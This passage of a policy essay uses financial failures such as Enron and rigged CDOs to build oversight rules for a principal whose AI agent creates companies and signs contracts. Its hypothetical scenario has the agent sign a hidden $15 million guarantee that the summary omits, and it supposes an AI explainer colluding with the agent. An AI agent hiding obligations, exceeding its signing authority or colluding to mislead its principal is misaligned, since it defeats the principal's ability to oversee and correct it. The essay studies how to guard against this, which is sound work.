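Shareholders and lenders learned about all this from Enron's published accounts and relied on Andersen to check them. In February 2001, an internal Andersen email suggested concern about how Enron was disclosing the partnerships. A week later, an Andersen partner told Enron's audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosure for adequacy and would approve the accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. The article describes a report to Enron's board by Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002). Andersen dismissed that report as self-serving because the board had chosen its authors, and said that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco, one of the partnerships. If Enron did withhold it, Andersen was in a similar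 position to an honest explainer working from files the agent has edited.

The directors had heard some of the warnings. A U.S. Senate report on the board's role describes briefings in which Andersen told them about high-risk accounting. It also found that they approved LJM, a group of partnerships run by Fastow, with few questions. An explainer's warning therefore protects the principal only if somebody acts on it. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), the Powers report blamed "failures at many levels by many people" and concluded that Enron could have avoided many of the consequences.

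The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was mainly meant to make explanations more reliable. It created a public body to oversee auditors, barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made chief executives personally certify the accounts. It did not limit how many entities a company may own, although later accounting standards made it harder to leave those entities out of the accounts.

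### Bad assets that full disclosure does not reveal

Honest experts with complete information may not be enough to protect investors, even if they might have prevented both of these failures. In a working paper, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) describe how a seller can publish the composition of every security and still hide that it has rigged them.

The seller has loans in *N* classes. A class might be mortgages from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", whose loans will all default. The seller knows which classes these are, but buyers know only roughly how many to expect. The seller pools the loans into *M* securities of *D* loans each. In the simplest version, a security pays a fixed amount unless too many of its loans default, in which case it pays nothing.

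Suppose there are 4,000 classes of 100 loans and 1,000 securities of 400 loans, and each loan in a security comes from a different class. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume each good loan has a 50 per cent chance of default. A security containing only good loans has 200 defaults on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If it pays whenever 230 or fewer loans default, it fails about 0.1 per cent of the time.

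Now suppose 80 classes, containing 8,000 loans, are lemons. If a seller spreads them evenly, each security gets eight, and about four of the 1,000 securities fail. A dishonest seller instead puts 60 in each of 133 securities. Those pools average 230 defaults, so nearly half of them fail, and the total number of failures rises to about 65. The seller profits because buyers pay the price of honestly mixed securities. In larger pools, a smaller proportion of lemons has the same effect. With 10,000 loans and the same safety margin of three standard deviations, 300 lemons, or 3 per cent, give a security about an even chance of failing.

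To detect this, a buyer can draw a line from each security to every class it contains. The rigged securities and the lemon classes form a dense subgraph, a cluster with unusually many lines between its members. Checking every set of 80 classes would find the cluster, but there are about 10¹⁶⁹ such sets. At this size, the buyer can compare securities in pairs instead, because two honest securities share about 40 classes and two rigged ones share about 75. In a much larger portfolio with more lemon classes, rigged securities may share too few lemons to stand out.

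Arora and colleagues assume that, for certain portfolio and cluster sizes, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a portfolio with such a cluster from a randomly mixed one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the portfolio's size. Their assumption is unproven and more specialised than the conjecture that P differs from NP. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) still conjectures that some related detection problems have no efficient solution, based on evidence from low-degree polynomials, a family of methods that researchers believe to be about as powerful as any efficient algorithm. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) challenges one form of that belief, but a flaw in the belief does not by itself provide an efficient way to find the clusters.

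The harm depends on the type of security. Arora and colleagues measure it as the lemon cost, which is how much 2*n* lemon classes reduce the expected payout when the seller places them to do the most damage. Selling the loans unpooled has a lemon cost of *n*. The other lemon costs, ignoring constant factors, are as follows.

| Security | Buyer can rule out rigging | Buyer cannot rule out rigging |
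|---|---|---|
| Pays in full or not at all | *nN*/(*M*√*D*) | *n*√(*N*/*M*) |
| Senior tranche, which absorbs losses gradually | *nN*/(*MD*) | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) |

In both rows, rigging multiplies the cost by √(*MD*/*N*), the square root of the number of loans in each class. With 10,000 loans per class, the cost is 100 times higher. Since *N* is larger than *M* in the model, a rigged all-or-nothing security is worse for buyers than the unpooled loans, while a rigged senior tranche is still better. For CDOs that contain other all-or-nothing CDOs, the cost can rise from almost nothing to nearly the security's entire value. This supports counting layers when judging how simple a holding is.

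A more capable reader could search faster, but without a shortcut, even a computer a billion times faster would still have about 10¹⁶⁰ sets to try. An honest seller can't easily show that a portfolio has no cluster, because researchers know of no short proof of this for an arbitrary portfolio, although a dishonest seller could prove that a cluster exists by pointing to it. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove that the seller rigged the portfolio even after losing their money. An AI explainer could list every loan truthfully and still be unable to tell the principal whether somebody had arranged them unfairly.

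The explainer might do better by reading borrowers' files to find the bad loans. If it could identify them, it would only have to count how many went into each security. The hardness result assumes that buyers can't do this. That may often be true when the seller has better information, but an explainer that could read large numbers of loan files might reduce the seller's advantage. The model is also highly simplified, and its formulas are most reliable for very large portfolios.

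The selection of bad assets is also a concern in practice. American regulators alleged that Goldman Sachs let an investor who was betting against a CDO called Abacus help choose its mortgages, and the CDO's buyers lost almost 1 billion dollars within months. This did not require a mathematical trap, because the buyers did not know how Goldman had selected the assets.

An agent loyal to the principal has no reason to rig its own holding this way. The result matters more if the agent buys complex securities from others or resells parts of the holding. But calculations about a holding can be hard even when nobody is cheating. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) cites later proofs that it can be computationally intractable to price options on options or to estimate how many failures a small shock would cause in a financial system. An explainer can know every contract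 in a large network and still be unable to predict how the network will behave.

Zuckerman's remedy is to require the seller to combine the assets in a published pattern, and buyers can easily check that it has done so. The seller can still decide which asset goes where, but the pattern has no dense cluster in which to concentrate the lemons. Suppose each asset belongs to *d* securities, and every sufficiently small group of assets reaches at least *d* − Δ different securities per asset. The seller's gain from unfair placement is then at most 2Δ/*d* of a simple upper limit on the damage. With *d* at 20 and Δ at 1, that is 10 per cent. Such a rule about structure can make a holding easier to check even if it still has thousands of parts.

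### Rules that ask for simpler structures

After the crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, and IOSCO, an association of securities regulators, published 14 criteria for securitisations. The simplicity criteria call for assets with simple characteristics and a structure that is not overly complex, according to UNSW's *Criteria for identifying “simple, transparent and comparable” securitisations*. The others call for enough information about the assets, structure and parties, and for features that help investors compare products. The criteria therefore combine simplicity with explanation. The Basel Committee's *Criteria for identifying simple, transparent and comparable securitisations* (2015) warns that the criteria do not replace investors' own checks. A pool of similar mortgages can be easy to understand and still be a poor investment.

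The European Union wrote a similar label into law in a regulation that has applied since 2019. To qualify as "simple, transparent and standardised", a securitisation must contain loans of a similar type and no tranches of other securitisations, and its manager may not trade the loans at its own discretion. Banks that hold qualifying securities need less capital against them. Complex securitisations remain legal without this benefit, although a separate provision largely prohibits repackaging securitisations into new ones.

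The EU rules also address the explainer's incentives. An independent party must check a sample of the loans before the sale. Sellers may pay an authorised firm to verify that a securitisation qualifies for the label, but the firm's fee may not depend on its verdict, and the sellers remain legally responsible. These provisions reduce the conflict of interest that affected credit ratings, though sellers still choose and pay the verifier.

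American rules for large banks address a different need, the ability to take a holding apart. The Dodd-Frank Act requires these banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain the bank in detail and show how it could fail in an orderly way. In 2014, after reviewing early plans from 11 large banks, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told the banks to simplify their legal structures as well as improve their written plans. The simpler structures were to match legal entities more closely to lines of business. The agencies' later guidance asks the largest banks to set criteria for their legal entities, so that parts of the group can be sold or wound down in a crisis.

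In December 2016, the two agencies decided that Wells Fargo had not fixed weaknesses in its plan, including its criteria for legal entities. They barred it from setting up international bank entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries until it fixed them, and lifted the restrictions the following year. The agencies had expert staff and the legal power to demand any document, but they still wanted the structure to change. This suggests that a principal with a two-page summary should not expect an explanation alone to make version B easy to dismantle.

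### Rules that ask for better explanations

The EU chose to explain the complexity of products sold to ordinary investors more than to limit it. Since 2018, sellers of many packaged investments have had to give retail customers a key information document of no more than three pages. The product's manufacturer writes it in a fixed format covering risks, possible returns, costs and how to withdraw money early. Some documents must carry a warning that the product is "not simple and may be difficult to understand". The investor can then decline the product, but the warning does not make it simpler.

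The European Commission paid for tests in which consumers read draft formats of disclosure documents for investment products and answered questions about the products. Such tests can improve a document by showing which version people understand best, but they don't show whether its content is accurate. In January 2018, weeks after the documents became compulsory, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority warned that some of their performance scenarios might look too optimistic. The prescribed method relied on recent returns, which had been strong in some markets. A customer who understood the scenarios perfectly could have had a less accurate forecast than one who skipped them. The EU later changed the method.

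Tax authorities have a similar problem, because they have to explain rules that they cannot simplify themselves. In *Simplexity*, the legal scholars Blank and Osofsky (2017) use the title word for clear and simple explanations of law that do not highlight the complexity underneath. They studied plain-language guidance from the US Internal Revenue Service, which sometimes presents contested law as settled, adds the agency's own interpretation, or leaves out exceptions. They found that these departures sometimes benefit the government and sometimes the taxpayer, so they can't all be attempts to collect more tax. The agency has to choose between describing the law accurately and making it understandable.

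An explainer might tell the principal in version B that a parent company does not owe its subsidiaries' debts. This states the general rule clearly but leaves out the exception for guarantees. An explainer with no reason to deceive anyone could still write it, and a reader who tests the sentence for clarity would probably approve it.

Such simplifications are especially risky for people who have nobody else to ask. *Simplicity Lost* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) argues that simplexity gives taxpayers without sophisticated advisers a less reliable version of the law. A wealthy taxpayer's accountant can look up the exception, but a principal who relies on an AI explainer because lawyers are expensive is more like a taxpayer who reads only the guidance.

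Other explanations can then repeat the simplified version. Cauble (2026) collected examples of third parties passing on the tax authority's informal guidance, partly from the websites of leading companies. A taxpayer who checks the guidance against such a website may be reading the same simplification twice. The authority also offers automated tools that display an answer after a taxpayer responds to a series of questions, which Cauble (2026) describes in a separate article. Two AI explainers that learned from the same guides could likewise give matching answers because both repeat the same simplification.

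In *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky (2021) consider adding warnings and references to the formal law, and changing the rules on when taxpayers may rely on guidance. Changing the reliance rules would matter most to someone who cannot follow the references, because it could shift the cost of a wrong explanation to whoever wrote it.

Congress has also tried to simplify the law itself. A 1998 act required the tax authority to report every year on sources of complexity and a congressional committee to analyse the complexity of major tax bills. *Simplicity Lost* found that the annual reports stopped in the early 2000s, and that the analyses were often vague and came too late to influence the bills. Blank and Osofsky blame poor design and a lack of political will and funding. A simplicity rule for an agent would need to apply before the agent signs a contract, since a report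 on complexity afterwards would also come too late.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The rating agencies and Andersen depended on fees from the companies they judged, whereas a principal can pay for an explainer directly. Investors once paid for credit ratings too, but ratings are easy to share with people who have not paid. This is rarely a problem for an explanation of one principal's holding, which is of little use to anyone else. Direct payment still leaves some conflicts of interest, since developers may train the explainer to please its readers. The agent must not choose the explainer, because it could pick a favourable one. In Tirole's model of a supervisor and an agent, the principal also has to make reporting a problem worth more to the supervisor than hiding it.

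Human experts were also too slow to read everything. A firm that gave 36 top ratings per working day had little time to examine individual mortgages. Arora and colleagues note that agencies used fairly simple simulations. An AI system could read every loan file in a pool and update its assessment daily, and it would probably have caught some of the bad mortgages.

More reading would not have fixed the other failures. Loan files don't include the probability that house prices will fall everywhere at once, so an AI reader would still have had to assume one. Andersen's staff had already noticed problems with Enron's disclosures, and Enron's directors had heard that its accounting was risky. Also, if an agent can create contracts as quickly as an explainer can read them, the principal may end up with a larger holding and no better understanding of it.

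Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated thousands of similar securities, so their mistakes affected many investors at once, and the downgrades led many of them to sell at the same time. AI explainers could make this problem worse if a few developers' models explain millions of holdings. Suppose an update lets a popular explainer detect a type of guarantee it used to miss. Thousands of principals might learn about their guarantees on the same morning and all try to sell property to cover them. The new explanations would be correct, but the sales could push prices down far enough for lenders to call on the guarantees.

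## Rules that combine explanation with limits on structure

Regulators dealing with complex securitisations and sprawling banks asked for simpler structures as well as better explanations, and a principal can ask an agent for both. Seven rules seem worth considering, and they address five failures. The explainer may state something false, leave something out or collude with the agent. The principal may misunderstand a good explanation, or may understand it and still be unable to take the holding apart.

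The rules are inferences from the evidence on summaries, sampling, debate and finance. None of the experiments behind that evidence tested the rules on an agent that builds companies, and the costs for version B are illustrative.

### A simple core with capped losses around it

Suppose the principal keeps $8 million in a core of ten ordinary positions and puts $2 million into a separate company for the agent. The company may own any subsidiaries and sign any contracts the agent chooses. The principal lends it nothing from the core, guarantees none of its obligations and keeps the core's accounts separate. The agent also has no power to sign for the core, which is safer than telling it not to. If the company guarantees a $15 million loan, the lender can take everything the company owns, but the principal loses at most $2 million.

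If complexity still adds one percentage point a year, the agent's 2 million earns about 129,000 dollars extra over five years. The full 10 million would have earned an extra 643,000, so the rule costs about 515,000 dollars. Lenders often want a guarantee from the owner of a small company, so the agent will also lose some deals and ask for exceptions. The cap works only if the principal doesn't keep refilling the company, since five losses of 2 million would use up the original 10 million.

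Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes a similar-looking structure but puts liability in the opposite place. An AI system runs an operating company day to day. A holding company under human control owns and directs it, can veto its decisions or shut it down, and bears ultimate liability. The operating company must keep to the purposes written into its articles, publish quarterly reports on its activities and finances, log significant decisions and undergo a yearly outside audit. A pilot in Cyprus is under development.

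In version B, the guarantee would appear in the log if the agent classed it as a significant decision, but it would not appear in the quarterly financial reports until the lender called on it.

Brensing wants to prevent people from using AI-run companies to escape responsibility. One objection is that the two tiers only move responsibility around and leave the humans behind the holding company as well protected as before. Brensing replies that an injured person would at least have an obvious company to sue, and that courts can hold owners liable if they set up a company to evade their legal obligations. A principal who wants a cap would have to keep the core outside the holding company. Somebody else may then lose what the principal protects, such as a tenant injured in a badly maintained building, who can't charge more for that risk as a lender can.

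A bond could protect such people. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes registering agents in three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status, with protections that encourage people to register voluntarily. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the registered party does not, and a dispute-settlement contract that both people and software can read. Outsiders could then see which agent they were dealing with and, in the top tier, that a bond backed it. But neither the identifier nor the bond would show them what the agent had already signed.

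The size of the bond would also be hard to set. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, warns that capital requirements often miss risks that do not appear on a balance sheet, as the losses on derivatives showed in 2008. The guarantee in version B is a risk of this kind, so a bond based only on the parent company's recorded debts would be far too small.

### A complexity limit with exceptions

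A principal who dislikes a fixed limit could let the agent exceed it for a stated gain. In the earlier notation, *r(s)* is the expected return from a structure, *c(s)* its complexity and *k* the limit. If the principal charges a price *p* for each unit of complexity above the limit, the agent should choose the structure that maximises

*r(s)* − *p* × max(0, *c(s)* − *k*).

A price of zero on complexity removes the limit, and a very high price makes it a strict simplicity rule. At prices in between, the agent can keep a complicated arrangement only if it earns enough to cover the price.

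Suppose the limit allows one company, 12 positions and no conditional obligations. The agent in version B would then have to request an exception for the guarantee, so the principal would learn of it. But if the request included only the gain of 150,000 dollars a year, the principal might well approve it. The request therefore also needs to include the worst loss and when it would fall due. A principal is much less likely to approve the guarantee without thinking after reading "The parent may have to pay 15 million dollars on demand if the building loses 20 per cent of its value."

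The stated gain is still the agent's own forecast. The principal can compare it with the actual saving after a year, but cannot undo the guarantee if the saving was smaller. The agent could also put forty conditional obligations into one long agreement, so the limit should count obligations, not documents. A yearly quota of perhaps ten exceptions would help with approval fatigue, because the agent would have to save its requests for the deals that matter most.

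### Refusing whatever nobody has explained

In version B, the guarantee stands even though the summary leaves it out. The principal could reverse this default by allowing the agent to sign only contracts that the explainer has described and the principal has approved. Leaving the guarantee out of the summary would then block the deal instead of hiding the guarantee.

If 340 of the 400 contracts are leases on a standard form, the principal can approve the form once instead of reviewing each lease. If the agent replaces a quarter of its contracts each year, about 15 of the 100 new ones will need a separate explanation, few enough for the principal to read properly. The agent will still lose some deals that cannot wait for approval. The rule also does little about misleading descriptions. An explainer might call the guarantee "customary parent support", and the principal might approve it.

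A more basic difficulty is that a private rule may not bind a lender who has never heard of it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that when someone signs for a company today, the other side may not know how far that person's authority extends. That authority often depends on documents and conversations the other side has never seen.

One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and would normally have limited liability. The proposal is mainly meant to let an injured person find out which company's AI systems acted and which humans stand behind it, but the design could also help a principal control an agent.

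An A-corp acts only through digital keys. Whoever holds its main key can do anything the company may lawfully do, and can issue lesser keys limited by amount, purpose or time. A public registry records the keys and their limits. For example, a key might allow deals in one type of asset, with obligations of up to $10,000, until a certain date. The other party's software checks the signature against the registry, and a deal outside the limits fails like a card payment over the cardholder's limit.

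With such a key, the agent in version B could not have given the guarantee. The lender's software would have rejected a promise of 15 million dollars, and the lender could hardly have claimed later that it had believed the agent was authorised.

This protection depends on who holds the main key. Arbel and colleagues would have the human owner give it to an AI manager, which could then sign the guarantee. For version B, it would be safer if the principal kept the main key and gave the agent a limited one, though that departs from their design and makes the company less autonomous. The limit would also have to cover the most a promise could cost, because a guarantee costs nothing on the day the agent signs it. The total would need a limit too, or the agent could make 1,500 promises of 10,000 dollars each.

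If a deal passes the check, the A-corp cannot escape it by arguing that one of its AI systems exceeded its role. This makes A-corps easier to trade with, but a principal who sets the limits carelessly must accept the deals that result.

The registry would show which companies exist, who owns them and what each key may do. Signatures would also record who authorised each action. But the registry Arbel and colleagues describe does not list contracts or show how one company's promises affect another's. It also does not limit the number of companies. They expect registration costs and the inconvenience of running many companies to discourage agents from creating too many, and note that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But sixty is far fewer than millions, and the agent in version B had tax and liability reasons for each of its companies.

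### Who would have to check the keys

A key limit protects the principal only if lenders check it. Werbach hopes that legal protections and a market for insurance will make registration worthwhile without government mandates. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough, because some people harmed by AI systems never chose to deal with them, some agents will present false credentials, and some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues want the law to require agents to register, at least in high-risk fields, and to require businesses to check.

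Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, points out that when an agent has no owner to hold responsible, such a requirement in practice applies to the firms that sell it computing power or move its money. Those firms would bear much of the cost. Pearson expects this kind of system to catch mainly agents that were already fairly law-abiding, since others could use stolen credentials, run on their own hardware or get a willing human to open an account. Such evasion is less of a problem for a principal whose agent is loyal but careless.

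A bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress in May 2026 would allow "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib discuss it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*. The companies would have to declare their automation in their charters, include the word "Automatizada" in their names and be liable with their assets for harm their agents cause. But the bill would not create a registry of keys or require disclosure of ownership, so a lender would know that an AI system ran the company but not what that system was allowed to sign.

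The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that corporate personhood would give AI broad access to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues answer that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration and revocable keys would bring them under legal control. The technology for checking signatures is mature, but AI Frontiers describes efforts to identify and track agents as still at an early stage. For now, a principal would need a narrower arrangement, such as an outside firm that holds the companies' signing key and refuses to sign unapproved documents.

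### An inventory that does not come from the agent

Because sampling cannot find a contract missing from the list, the principal needs an inventory from registries, custodians, banks and lenders. If the inventory shows 61 companies and the agent reports 60, the principal knows something is wrong before reading any contracts. The inventory helps catch omissions and false statements about what exists, but it does not help the principal understand what the contracts mean.

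In version B, the most useful step is to ask the lenders for all their agreements with the group. If there are ten lenders and each letter takes a lawyer an hour, this costs 4,000 dollars.

Company registers are less reliable than they may seem, even for finding the companies. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, explains that the owner named in a register may be only a stand-in. He filed an annual report for a Delaware corporation without naming a director, and in August 2017 the state's website still listed it as in good standing. He also describes an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents.

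Disclosure rules have changed since then, though not always towards more openness. The EU now requires disclosure of the people who ultimately own a company. The United States passed a similar law in 2021, but Arbel and colleagues note that it currently exempts companies created in the country.

LoPucki worried about companies and other legal entities that no human controls, which he calls algorithmic entities. Even if the law does not treat an AI system as a person, the system can use the rights of a company it runs, including the right to own property and form more companies. LoPucki expected such entities to do best in crime, because nobody could imprison them and a company would conceal that an algorithm was in charge. Banning them in one country would not be enough, since companies can move. Six of the eight foreign jurisdictions he surveyed let companies both enter and leave their legal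 systems.

He thought that preventing or controlling these entities would require direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on algorithmic control of companies, disclosure of companies' ultimate human owners, and automated international tracing of money. He doubted that governments would do all this in time. If they did, investigators could see who owned a company and where its money went, but they might still miss a dormant guarantee.

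Version B is not an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense, because the principal can still dismiss the agent. However, naming a human owner does not ensure human control. The principal owns all sixty companies but could not say what most of them have promised.

### An explainer and an examination on the principal's side

To discourage collusion, the principal should choose the explainer, preferably from a different provider than the agent's, and reward it for documenting dangers that the agent's account leaves out. The main cost may be false alarms. If the explainer wrongly flags 2 per cent of 399 harmless contracts, a lawyer has to read about eight of them, which costs 1,600 dollars.

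A principal could also test the explainer on the holding itself. A lawyer would add ten invented guarantees to a copy of the files, some in documents labelled as maintenance contracts, and count how many the explainer reports. Finding nine would be encouraging, but the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent. The lawyer would remove the invented clauses before anyone relied on the report. The test provides little evidence about unusual wording that the lawyer did not think of, which an explainer from another provider may also miss.

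A principal can misunderstand even a complete report, so the principal would have to pass the prediction test before the agent signs any contract that could cost more than a tenth of the money. A principal who fails can learn more or refuse the contract. The complexity limit then depends partly on the principal, because someone who understands loans well can safely approve structures that would be unsuitable for someone else.

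If the lawyer based the questions on the summary instead of the contracts, the principal could get full marks without hearing of the guarantee. The lawyer would therefore need to read the contracts, which would cost 6,000 dollars for the 30 loan agreements in the earlier example. The explainer should not see the questions in advance, or it may teach the principal only what the test covers. Since people forget, the principal would also need a new test every year or so.

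### Taking part of the holding apart without the agent

A principal can go further than a bank's living will, which is only a plan, by selling or closing one subsidiary while the agent is switched off. A lawyer would do the work using only records kept outside the agent, then compare the time, price and necessary consents with the explainer's predictions.

Choosing a different subsidiary at random each year would be a poor way to find the guarantee, because with sixty subsidiaries there is only an 8 per cent chance of reaching the right one within five years. Starting with the largest borrower would be better. The principal could also rehearse on paper first by asking the lender what it would need before releasing everyone liable for the loan, since a full answer would name the parent company.

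A paper rehearsal costs little more than sending a letter. A real sale involves fees and perhaps tax, and may give up a good asset, but it might reveal that nobody outside the agent has a password, or that a buyer wants documents the agent never saved. The principal could also suspend the agent's keys for a week to see which payments stop.

Brensing's proposal includes steps for permanently ending an AI system's control. After certain triggers, such as a crime or a serious security breach, the operating company loses its autonomy. If the structure is then dissolved, the holding company takes direct control, discloses the company's activities and finances, and distributes the remaining assets. The company's lenders and option holders still keep their rights. The principal might also be unable to find a buyer when property prices are falling, even if a trial in a calm market succeeded.

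### The seven rules compared

| Rule | Failure it mainly addresses | Main cost | What it leaves open | Effect on the guarantee in version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple core, capped losses elsewhere | Inability to dismantle; also limits the damage from other failures | Extra return on the core | Losses up to the cap; court claims against the owner | Limits the loss to 2 million dollars |
| Complexity limit with exceptions | Omission; inability to dismantle | Lost deals and time spent on requests | The agent's forecasts may be wrong | Exposes it before signing |
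| Inventory from outside sources | False statement; omission | Searches and letters | Parties nobody thinks to ask | Exposes it if the lender replies fully |
| Principal's own explainer, rewarded for omissions | Omission; collusion | Fees and false alarms | Shared error; missing files | Probably exposes it if the contract is on file |
| Prediction test before approval | Misunderstanding | Time for the lawyer and principal | Contracts the lawyer has not read | Exposes it if the lawyer has read the loan agreement |
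| Trial dismantling without the agent | Inability to dismantle | Fees, tax and perhaps a good asset | Conditions in a crisis | Exposes it if the trial includes the right loan |
| Nothing unexplained is allowed | Omission | Delay and lost deals | Misleading descriptions; effects of contracts in combination | Blocks it if someone enforces the limit on signing |

### Which rules to pay for

The letters, the loan agreements and the false alarms in version B would together cost about 12,000 dollars, a small part of the extra return. Any one of these checks might have exposed the guarantee. A principal should probably start with them and with a default that stops the agent from signing anything unexplained.

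The simple core is much more expensive, at about 515,000 dollars over five years, but it works even if nobody finds the guarantee. In the earlier example, the lender had a 3 per cent chance of calling on the guarantee each year, or about 14 per cent over five years, and a call cost the parent 6 million dollars on average. A cap of 2 million dollars would reduce that average by at least 4 million, so the cap is worth at least 565,000 dollars over the five years, slightly more than it costs. If the chance of a call were 2 per cent a year, this minimum would fall to about 384,000 dollars, and the case for the core would be weaker.

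These figures assume that the guarantee stays hidden. If the other checks revealed it, the principal would refuse it before the agent signed, so the better those checks work, the less the core adds. The core protects only against whatever they miss, which nobody can estimate very well. Someone whose entire savings are in the holding might still reasonably pay for the core, but an investor with a hundred similar holdings, each unable to affect the others, could probably do without it.
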